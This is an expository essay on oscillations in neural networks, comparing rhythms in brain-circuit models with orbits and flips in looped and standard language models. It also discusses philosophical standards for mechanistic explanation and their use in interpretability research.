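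Linearising around the single fixed point did not explain the orbit, so the researchers ran many short simulations from states along the orbit, each with different random input. Noise determined when the activity left either slow region, but the activity then crossed to the other region in a step or two, along much the same path whatever the noise. Two groups of three "kick neurons" became active at the start of each crossing, and larger groups of neurons appeared to accumulate noise until it pushed the kick neurons past their threshold.

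As this account predicts, silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current state. Removing the noise that reached them through the larger groups had the same effect, and doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot. Similar changes to other neurons left the switching intact. The researchers compared runs with identical random input, so chance differences in the noise can't explain the results. These results are strong evidence that the kick neurons start the switches.

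It doesn't show that a regular rhythm is useful. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is 5% however long the current state has lasted, so the intervals between switches vary widely, with a standard deviation about 97% of their mean. A network that switched at regular intervals would imitate this model less well. The network needs to move around the orbit to do its task, but any regularity in the timing is probably a by-product.

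### Orbits in looped language models

Most language models run each layer only once when they process a word, so their internal state has no loop in which to oscillate. Looped models, or recurrent-depth models, instead send the state through the same block of layers many times before predicting the next word.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and plotted how its state changed for selected tokens (words or parts of words). For many tokens, the state converged to a fixed point. For others, such as the "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette, it orbited, and for a few it drifted steadily in one direction.

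The same patterns appeared when the researchers started the loop from different random states, which suggests that the orbits attract nearby activity, as limit cycles do. Geiping and colleagues propose that the orbits might help with tasks such as arithmetic and that the model might use the drifts to count loops. They did not test whether altering either pattern changes the model's answers, so these functions are speculative.

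The examples were also unusual. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified the state's path for every token in a large set of maths questions. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots, 0.13% of tokens had orbits, and 2.5% of questions contained at least one. Without the prompt, only 0.01% of tokens had them.

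These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. They counted a state as settled if its cosine similarity to the final state was at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops. That allows an angle of up to 18°, so smaller orbits counted as fixed points. The evidence therefore shows that large orbits are rare, but not that they are unimportant, since a single number in a maths question can determine the answer. In the question with the largest orbit, most measures of the layers' attention changed little from loop to loop, but the researchers did not test whether the answer depended on the orbit.

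A researcher who stops the loop too early could also mistake a slowly shrinking spiral for an orbit. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in the same model settle after different numbers of loops, with little relation to their position in the text.

Blayney and colleagues also describe a much more common kind of cycle. In most of the looped models they studied, the state after a complete loop stops changing, but the states after the individual layers still differ from one another. In a block with four layers, the state therefore cycles through the same four values, though a researcher who checks it only once per loop sees a fixed point. The architecture sets the period, so this is not an emergent rhythm. The omelette token's orbit is different because its state keeps changing from one loop to the next, with a period that nobody chose.

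### Rotations across the layers of an ordinary language model

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for cycles in Llama 3.1 8B, which has no loop, by treating depth as time. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention step and an MLP step, which gives 64 points at which to record the state. For each of the state's 4,096 units, they plotted the activation against its rate of change from one point to the next. The paths made 10.74 full rotations on average, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the layer order. They describe the paths as similar to unstable periodic orbits.

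Plotting the data's rate of change against its value could produce these rotations without any periodic process. When a quantity rises, its rate of change is positive, so the path moves right in the upper half of the plot, and when it falls, the path moves left in the lower half. Any quantity that rises and falls smoothly therefore goes round clockwise, and one that does so ten times makes about ten turns, even if the timing is irregular.

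The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling destroys the smoothness of the sequence along with any periodicity. A better control would use random sequences that are as smooth as the real ones but have no preferred period. Alternating between attention and MLP steps, which change the state by different amounts, might also add turns. Recording only one point per layer would show how much the alternation contributes.

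Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the state to new positions at several depths. After changes in the middle layers, the state tended to return towards its usual path, whereas changes at the first or last layer had more variable or lasting effects. This is evidence that the path is stable in the middle of the model, at least for the single prompt they used as a reference. The experiment does not test the rotations, because a path can be stable without rotating.

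"Oscillation" also means something different in Llama than in a looped model. A looped model applies the same rule at every step, so a cycle can continue for as long as the loop runs, and researchers can test whether activity returns to the cycle after a disturbance. Llama has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Its activations can rise and fall from layer to layer, but it has no repeated rule that would make them cycle, so the definition of a limit cycle does not apply.

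It might apply approximately if a single rule described all the layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a linear rule to the changes between layers for each topic. It notes that the measures used by Fernando and Guitchounts describe how much and how fast the state changes, but not in which directions. The eigenvalues of a fitted rule could reveal a frequency. Researchers could test whether that frequency is meaningful by fitting the rule to the first half of the layers and checking whether it predicts the rotations in the second half.

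### Oscillations that help, and oscillations that only report

Felix Effenberger and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, asked whether oscillations can improve a network's performance. They built recurrent networks from damped oscillators, units that respond to input with an oscillation that gradually dies away. On standard pattern-recognition tasks, these networks learned faster, tolerated more noise and needed fewer parameters than networks of non-oscillating units. Giving the oscillators different natural frequencies improved the results further.

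The oscillations were built in, so they were not emergent. The results show that a network can benefit from oscillating units, but not that a rhythm that arises by itself, in a brain or a trained network, does anything useful. Oscillating units also differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Without input, each follows the equation

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

A unit of this kind has two variables, x and its rate of change, so it can store more about its past than a unit with one variable. When γ is smaller than ω, the unit oscillates while its activity fades at the rate γ. Lowering ω to equal γ would stop the oscillation but keep both variables and the rate of fading. If networks of these modified units, with their input rescaled to match, learned as well as the oscillating networks, the oscillation would not be the source of the advantage.

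In *Over and above frequency* (2023), Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that a gamma rhythm indicates which cells and pathways are active and what operations the circuit is performing, but does not by itself carry out any particular cognitive function. If so, researchers can learn about a circuit from its gamma rhythm even if the brain makes no use of the rhythm.

The two positions are compatible, because one is about what oscillations can do in an engineered network and the other is about what gamma does in a brain. They would conflict only if someone inferred how the brain uses gamma from the success of the engineered networks. That inference is weak, since a brain might get the same advantages in another way.

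A correlation between a rhythm and behaviour doesn't show that the network uses the rhythm either. One influential theory of memory for sequences holds that neurons representing successive items fire at successive phases of theta. *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* tested this idea with human recordings and trained networks. In the networks, the phase at which units fired did vary with an item's position, but the phases didn't follow the order of the items in either the networks or the recordings. A researcher could therefore infer something about an item's position from the phase of a unit's firing, even though the proposed code was wrong. Even if the phases had followed the order of the items, that wouldn't have shown that other neurons use this information.

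### Removing a rhythm and nothing else

Ideally, researchers would test whether a circuit uses a rhythm by removing the rhythm and keeping everything else the same. In an artificial network, they could find the directions in which activity oscillates and, at every step, replace the activity along those directions with its average over a cycle. They would leave the activity in all other directions, the connections and the random input unchanged.

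Even removing only the rhythm can change a unit's average output. Suppose a unit with a ReLU receives an input of 1 + 2 sin θ, where θ is the phase of the rhythm. Its average output is about 1.22, because the ReLU cuts off the negative part of each cycle. Without the rhythm, the input and output are both a steady 1, so the average output is 18% lower. Performance might fall because of this weaker output and not the missing rhythm. Researchers would therefore need to add a constant to restore each unit's average output.

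Another test is to shift the rhythm's phase without changing anything else about it. In a phase-coding network trained by Pals and colleagues, if the phase stores the memory, shifting the internal rhythm by half a cycle after the stimulus ends should make the network report the other stimulus from then on. If the memory is stored elsewhere and the phase only follows it, the phase should drift back.

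These experiments are much harder in brains. The inhibitory cells that help produce gamma also control how strongly other cells fire, so silencing them changes both. Keeping the inhibition but making its timing irregular is also difficult. When Cardin and colleagues activated inhibitory PV cells in mouse cortex with random flashes of light, gamma became stronger, because the circuit resonates at those frequencies. Experimenters also can't hold thousands of neurons at their average activity, or repeat a trial with exactly the same noise.

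*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) reports a near-ideal experiment on small looped networks that solve puzzles. As one of these networks, FPRM, approaches the solution to a Sudoku, its state flips from side to side at every step. The flips shrink slowly and keep disturbing the rest of the state. A component that shrinks by 2% per step takes about 342 steps to fall to a thousandth of its original size, and one that shrinks by 4% takes about 169. If the slower component drives the faster one, the whole network settles at the slower rate.

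The researchers removed the flipping component once, near the solution, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Linear equations accurately predicted how the network would respond and how much sooner it would settle. The removal cut the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations without changing the answer, so at this stage the rhythm was a by-product that slowed settling.

Earlier in the process, the flips may help the network reach the right answer. In a second experiment, Park and Rusch estimated the direction of the flips and halved all later movement along it. When they started this before the network had settled on an answer, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a similar amount of movement along a direction without flips lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (0 to 2.8). Suppressing the flips after the answer had stabilised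 had no effect.

The two intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that the flipping direction matters more than the control direction. The researchers could check this by comparing the two interventions directly on the same puzzles. The loss could also come from suppressing any slow, steady progress along the flipping direction, because the intervention halves all movement along it, including the flips.

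A small change to the experiment would separate the two. At each step, the researchers could replace the movement along the flipping direction with the average of the current and previous movements. Flips of equal size would cancel because their signs alternate, but steady movement would continue at full speed. If accuracy still fell, the network would need the flips. If it did not, the original drop in accuracy probably came from slowing the steady movement, and the flips would be a by-product throughout.

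## Proposed standards for an adequate explanation

Whether an experiment has explained a rhythm depends partly on what one expects an explanation to do. Philosophers of neuroscience have proposed several standards, and the two-population loop is a good test case for them because its behaviour is already known. In that loop, the excitatory cells excite one another with strength a and drive the inhibitory cells with strength c, and the inhibitory cells suppress the excitatory cells with strength b. With bc = 10 and a response time τ of 10 ms, the loop begins to oscillate at about 48 Hz when a rises above 2.

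### Variables that correspond to parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism behind it. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts (rule quoted in full in Ross, 2015, *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*). A model that fails this test may still describe or predict the phenomenon, but in their view it does not explain it.

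The loop's equations pass. E and I correspond to the average activity of two groups of cells, and a, b and c to connections between them. But near the resting state, the two equations combine into a single one for x, the departure of excitatory activity from rest:

τ²x″ + (2 − a)τx′ + (bc + 1 − a)x = 0

This is a damped oscillator, the kind of model that Spyropoulos and colleagues matched to gamma rhythms in monkeys. Someone could estimate its coefficients from a recording without knowing that inhibitory cells exist, and the fitted equation would predict x as well as the original pair of equations.

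The two descriptions differ in what they can predict about an intervention. Suppose a is 1.8 and an experimenter holds the inhibition at its resting level, so it no longer follows the excitatory cells. The pair of equations predicts that the oscillation will stop and any disturbance will grow about 2.7-fold every 12.5 ms, until the response curve flattens. The fitted equation has no term for inhibition, so it can't predict what will happen.

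Kaplan and Craver's rule is weaker than it sounds. According to Ross, Kaplan requires only that some of a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, and adds that the explanation improves as the model includes more relevant detail. By that measure, the full-scale CA1 model by Bezaire and colleagues should explain theta very well, since nearly everything in it corresponds to something in real tissue. But its reviewers complained that it lacked a mechanism for generating the rhythm.

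A defender could reply that only causally relevant details count, and that the modellers still had to separate these from the rest. This is a good answer for the ivy cells, which were not necessary for theta, but it is less convincing for the five types of interneuron that were. Bezaire and colleagues knew that these five types were relevant and still could not say why a cycle lasts 128 ms.

### Putting the parts back together

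In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that philosophers have paid too much attention to how scientists take mechanisms apart and too little to how they put them back together. Under one influential definition, a mechanism runs from starting conditions to finishing conditions, which suits a sequence of steps but not a loop. Once parts interact through feedback, researchers have to compute what the parts do together over time.

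Their main example is the daily clock of the fruit fly. Mutations in the gene *period* can lengthen, shorten or abolish a fly's daily rhythm. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein both rise and fall every day, the protein about eight hours later. They proposed that the protein switches off its own gene. This cycle is easy to trace mentally: the protein builds up, the gene switches off, the protein breaks down and the gene switches on again. But this description also fits a system whose swings shrink until it settles at a constant level.

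In 1995, Albert Goldbeter modeled the cycle with five equations. With some reaction rates the system settled into a steady state, and with others it had a limit cycle with a period of about 24 hours. Changing how fast the protein breaks down could move the period from 19.3 to 64 hours, which might explain the mutants with fast and slow clocks.

Simulations can mislead if the computation isn't careful enough. In 1965 Brian Goodwin modelled a gene that makes messenger RNA, which makes a protein, which makes a repressor of the gene. He concluded that this loop could oscillate if two or three repressor molecules acted together. Three years later J. S. Griffith found that it takes about nine or more, which biologists considered unrealistic. As in the fly's three-neuron walking circuit, three equal stages each halve a disturbance, so the feedback has to amplify it more than eightfold. But n cooperating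 molecules can amplify a small relative change at most n times. Later modellers obtained oscillations with fewer molecules by making other steps nonlinear.

Explaining the two-population loop requires the same kind of calculation, because "excitatory cells drive inhibitory cells, which then suppress them" is true both at a = 1.8, where each cycle is 81% as large as the one before, and at a = 2.2, where the rhythm persists.

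But a model can pass this test with the wrong mechanism. Goldbeter's equations gave a daily rhythm, but the *period* protein cannot switch off its gene directly because it lacks the structure needed to bind to DNA. In mammals, it and another protein switch off the gene by disabling a complex that the gene needs. Bechtel and Abrahamsen can answer that they never treated the calculation as sufficient. They want equations whose terms correspond to parts and operations that experimenters have identified, so they keep Kaplan and Craver's requirement and add another. Biochemists found the error in the proposed mechanism, and modellers then had to check whether the corrected mechanism would still oscillate.

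The clock also shows that a correct explanation can address the wrong level. When researchers separated clock cells from the rat brain, individual cells had periods ranging from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. The animal's rhythm is far more regular. Didier Gonze and colleagues simulated 1,000 clock cells and reproduced this spread of periods when the cells did not interact. When each cell responded to the average level of a signalling molecule, they all synchronized. Feedback inside a cell explains why that cell oscillates, but the animal's rhythm is regular because of the network.

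### Details that make no difference

Some scientists want to know why very different systems behave alike. Ross's example is a large class of neurons that fire slowly when their input is just above threshold and speed up smoothly as it increases. Such neurons occur in crabs, rats and people, and they differ greatly in their ion channels. There are more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that models of all these neurons, near the threshold, can be transformed into the same equation:

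θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r measures how far the input is above threshold. When r is negative the neuron rests, and when r is positive it fires at a rate proportional to √r, so quadrupling r doubles the rate.

Ross argues that θ corresponds to no particular part of a neuron, so the equation fails Kaplan and Craver's test. It still helps to explain why the neurons behave alike, because the proof shows that their differences do not affect this behaviour. Adding the channels of a crab neuron would make the explanation worse, since it would no longer apply to rat neurons. Kaplan and Craver regard a similarity between systems as merely suggestive, because it does not explain what happens in any one of them. Ross replies that neuroscientists sometimes want to explain the similarity itself.

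Batterman and Rice (2014) defend the general idea in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a highly simplified model explains real systems because there is an account of why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant, not because the model shares features with them. One of their examples is a fluid model in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid. It looks nothing like water but correctly reproduces how fluid flows through a pipe. Repeatedly averaging over small regions shows that the flow depends on particles interacting only locally, conserving quantities such as momentum, and moving in a sufficiently symmetrical way.

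The two-population loop has an explanation of this kind too. Close to a Hopf bifurcation at which the rhythm grows smoothly from nothing, the size A of the oscillation in almost any system follows

A′ = μA − kA³

where μ is how fast a tiny oscillation grows and k is how strongly growth slows as the oscillation gets larger. The size settles at √(μ/k). In the loop, μ is (a − 2)/2τ, so raising a from 2.1 to 2.2 makes the rhythm about 1.4 times as large. The kinds of ion channel and the exact shape of the response curve matter only through μ and k. The result also tells an experimenter what to look for. A loop of this kind starts with tiny swings at close to 48 Hz, while Ross's neurons start with full-sized spikes at a rate near zero.

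But an ING network, with one inhibitory population and a delay, can start to oscillate in the same way and follow the same equation. The equation therefore explains why the rhythm grows as it does, but it isn't enough to determine which connections to cut.

In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Lange (2015) raises three objections to Batterman and Rice. First, if a simple model explains a real fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid should equally explain the model, which nobody believes. Second, belonging to the class looks like just another shared feature. Third, an explanation that relies on a shared feature, such as a symmetry, need not explain why so many systems have that feature.

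*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, replies that the pattern across systems is what needs explaining, and that neither the model nor any single fluid explains the other. Without an account of why the omitted details are irrelevant, the resemblance between the model and a fluid could be a coincidence.

This last point is strong. A reviewer made much the same complaint about the two theta models, which nobody had linked by a systematic reduction.

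Lange's objection about shared features is harder to dismiss. Every circuit that follows the equation for A has a resting state that loses stability through a growing oscillation, and in the loop this depends on connections that someone could change. The proof that other details are irrelevant explains the pattern, but it does so by identifying what the circuits have in common. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about which of these steps to call the explanation.

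The accounts conflict less when each is matched to the question it answers. Levenstein and colleagues treat theories as tools for solving problems, so what counts as a solution depends on the problem, and scientists often leave the criteria unstated. To find which cells to silence, researchers need a model whose parts correspond to parts of the circuit. To predict whether the cells will oscillate, and how fast, they need a calculation. To explain why different circuits behave alike, they need to show that the differences don't matter. None of these explanations would show whether the rhythm is useful to the animal.

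### What interpretability researchers propose

Interpretability researchers need such standards in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that explained the same model's performance on the same task with contradictory mechanisms. To deal with such cases, the paper first sets conditions that any mechanistic explanation must meet. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and trace a continuous chain of causes.

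The condition about real entities is close to Kaplan and Craver's rule. The causal chain fits a network that computes in a fixed order, but has the weakness Bechtel and Abrahamsen found in older accounts of mechanism. In the two-population loop, the chain from excitatory to inhibitory cells and back never ends, and following it step by step amounts to running the simulation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare valid explanations by their virtues, which are properties they take to be signs of truth. These include familiar ones, such as accuracy, simplicity and success on new data. Another is co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than separately. Suppose someone thinks that two connections belong to a single loop, and that there is a 50% chance this loop produces the rhythm. Cutting either connection then has a 50% chance of stopping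 the rhythm, but separate tests of the two cuts must have the same result. The explanation therefore gives a 50% chance that both cuts stop the rhythm, while treating them as independent would give 25%. Co-explanation is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, which here is one bit.

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. This standard is useful for rhythms because a modeller can often match a different frequency by changing a poorly known time constant. Their formal definition does not quite capture the idea, because it requires only that no small edit improve the logarithm of the explanation's accuracy minus its complexity. A model with a time constant tuned to give 48 Hz would pass, since any nearby value fits worse, even though the modeller could just as easily have tuned it to 60 Hz. Precision, another virtue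 on their list, would expose the problem if the time constant is treated as unknown, because the model's predictions would then be spread over many frequencies.

Of the four methods that Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess, circuit analysis does well on accuracy and testability but poorly on unification and general laws, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time. They are most positive about compact proofs, in which a researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it on a task. A good explanation lets the researcher prove a high minimum with little computation.

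Running the network on every possible input also gives an exact result, but it takes a huge amount of computation and needs no explanation. Compact proofs therefore offer a way to measure the difference Bedau described for simulations, between deriving a behaviour and understanding it. For the two-population loop, simulating thousands of starting states would be the long proof, and the conditions on a and bc would be a short one for activity near rest. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

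*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Changing a sparse autoencoder's settings can split a feature into several narrower ones, and researchers often treat this as a failure to find the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. In their view, a way of dividing up a network is good if it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

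The loop supports pluralism, within limits. A researcher can describe it by its excitatory and inhibitory activity (E and I) or by the size and phase of its oscillation. E and I are better for predicting what a drug will do to one type of cell, while size and phase are better for predicting how the rhythm recovers from a push. The sum and difference of E and I would predict undisturbed activity equally well, but few experiments act on either quantity alone, so pluralism doesn't make every description equally useful. It also doesn't settle the case of the two contradictory mechanisms, because two descriptions can both be correct only if they are compatible.

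Williams and colleagues accept that interpretability researchers can contribute to this philosophical work, but argue that they would risk repeating old debates if they did it alone. Their best evidence is a case in which philosophers' criticism changed the experiments. Researchers had trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team described the result as the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes generalised poorly and argued that a belief must also affect what the system does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and tested whether changing the activations changed the outputs. This case shows that philosophers can improve an experiment, but not that interpretability would have stalled without them.

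Hu and colleagues propose principles that are closer to a research procedure. Besides separating causal relevance from causal role, they advise researchers to treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern of activity, as a hypothesis. They also distinguish between information that someone can read from a network and information that the network uses, much as Levinstein and Herrmann did.

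Another of their principles is that after working out what each part does, researchers must find out how the parts depend on one another. This is Bechtel and Abrahamsen's point about putting the parts back together. Their example is a study of mice preparing to move, in which neurons in both halves of the brain held the plan. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its previous course, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing one side alone.

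Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. For example, independently trained sparse autoencoders can find different features that span much the same space. Their approach resembles Batterman and Rice's search for details that don't matter, but is weaker because observing that a pattern persists in 30 networks does not show why it persists. Ermentrout and Kopell's proof, by contrast, covers every model that meets its conditions.

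None of these frameworks comes with evidence that explanations that satisfy it are more often correct. Researchers could test this on networks with planted algorithms. They would score several explanations of each network without knowing which algorithm was planted, then check whether the highest-scoring one was correct.

### From simulated brains to artificial networks

The case for learning from simulated rhythms is an argument by analogy. Modellers could read every variable in their simulations and still needed years to explain some of the rhythms, so reading every weight of an artificial network may not be enough to explain it. The CA1 model is a counterexample to the claim that full access guarantees an explanation, but showing that artificial networks will be equally hard to explain takes much more evidence. Disputed rhythms also attract more attention than solved ones, so the disputes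 over theta and gamma may make rhythms seem harder to explain than they usually are. Bos and colleagues, for example, traced a 64 Hz rhythm to particular connections in a single paper.

Full access is the feature that simulated brain circuits and artificial neural networks most clearly share. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network, and conclude that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity. They are optimistic because measurements this good make regularities like the edge of stability easier to discover and test. Their optimism is compatible with the history of theta, because access makes explanations easier to test but researchers still have to think of them.

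Access to a network's internals is in one respect less useful for a trained artificial network than for a simulated brain circuit. Researchers knew which variables in the CA1 model belonged to basket cells, so they knew what to mute. The units of a trained network have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what its parts are before they can remove them.

Recurrent and looped networks have feedback, as brain circuits do, so researchers need to ask of both whether a steady state is stable, whether a cycle survives a disturbance, and what sets its period. An ordinary language model has no feedback while it processes a single word, so lessons about limit cycles don't apply there. But when the model writes a long answer, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, which creates feedback. An explanation of how the model processes one word may then fail to predict behaviour that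 develops over thousands of words, just as a description of one round of the two-population loop does not show whether the rhythm will last.

The lessons about ablation apply even without feedback. Researchers have observed self-repair within a single pass of a language model, so they no longer need the analogy to brain circuits to know that a part can matter more than the effect of removing it suggests.

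The number of parameters matters mainly relative to how much behaviour constrains them. Prinz and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of working lobster circuits partly because they required only 15 features of the rhythm to be right. A language model has billions of weights, but it must also predict a wide variety of text, which rules out many settings of those weights. We therefore can't infer from the lobster circuits how many different mechanisms would produce a whole language model's behaviour. It is safer to expect many possible mechanisms when a circuit explains one narrow task, since Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that passed the same test in that setting, even in tiny networks.

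Researchers train a network to do a task, so they can measure whether an internal rhythm helps it do that task, which is rarely possible in a simulation built from anatomy. But training selects for overall performance, and a network can still contain by-products. In the Sudoku network that Park and Rusch studied, for example, the late flips only slowed settling. Researchers therefore still shouldn't assume that a rhythm has a function, but in a trained network they have a better way to check.

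Unlike a living brain, both an artificial network and a brain simulation can be rerun exactly, the simulation by reusing the same random numbers. However, simulating a few seconds of activity in the CA1 model took hours on thousands of processors, whereas a small language model can process a sentence in a fraction of a second. This speed makes it practical to remove parts in combination. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and researchers could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Fast reruns make it easier to find small backups, but researchers can still miss redundancy spread over many parts.

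The last difference weakens the analogy most. A simulation is supposed to match a brain, while an artificial network is itself what researchers want to explain. Much of the work on theta and gamma went into checking whether models matched living tissue, for example whether neurogliaform cells really fire 55 times per second. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem, so explaining a system they can read completely should take less time than the neuroscientists needed. Some of the neuroscientists' difficulty still applies, because the CA1 model's 128 ms cycle was a puzzle within the simulation, regardless of what happens in a rat.

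The same problem arises when researchers study a stand-in for the model people use. A transcoder replacement, a smaller model or an earlier version from the same training run may work differently from that model, and matching outputs are as weak a test of shared mechanism as matching theta rhythms. The problem also arises when scientists train a network on data about proteins or brains in order to learn about proteins or brains. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in such a network as a source of hypotheses about the world, because the network may have learned to predict the data in a way unrelated to how nature produced them.
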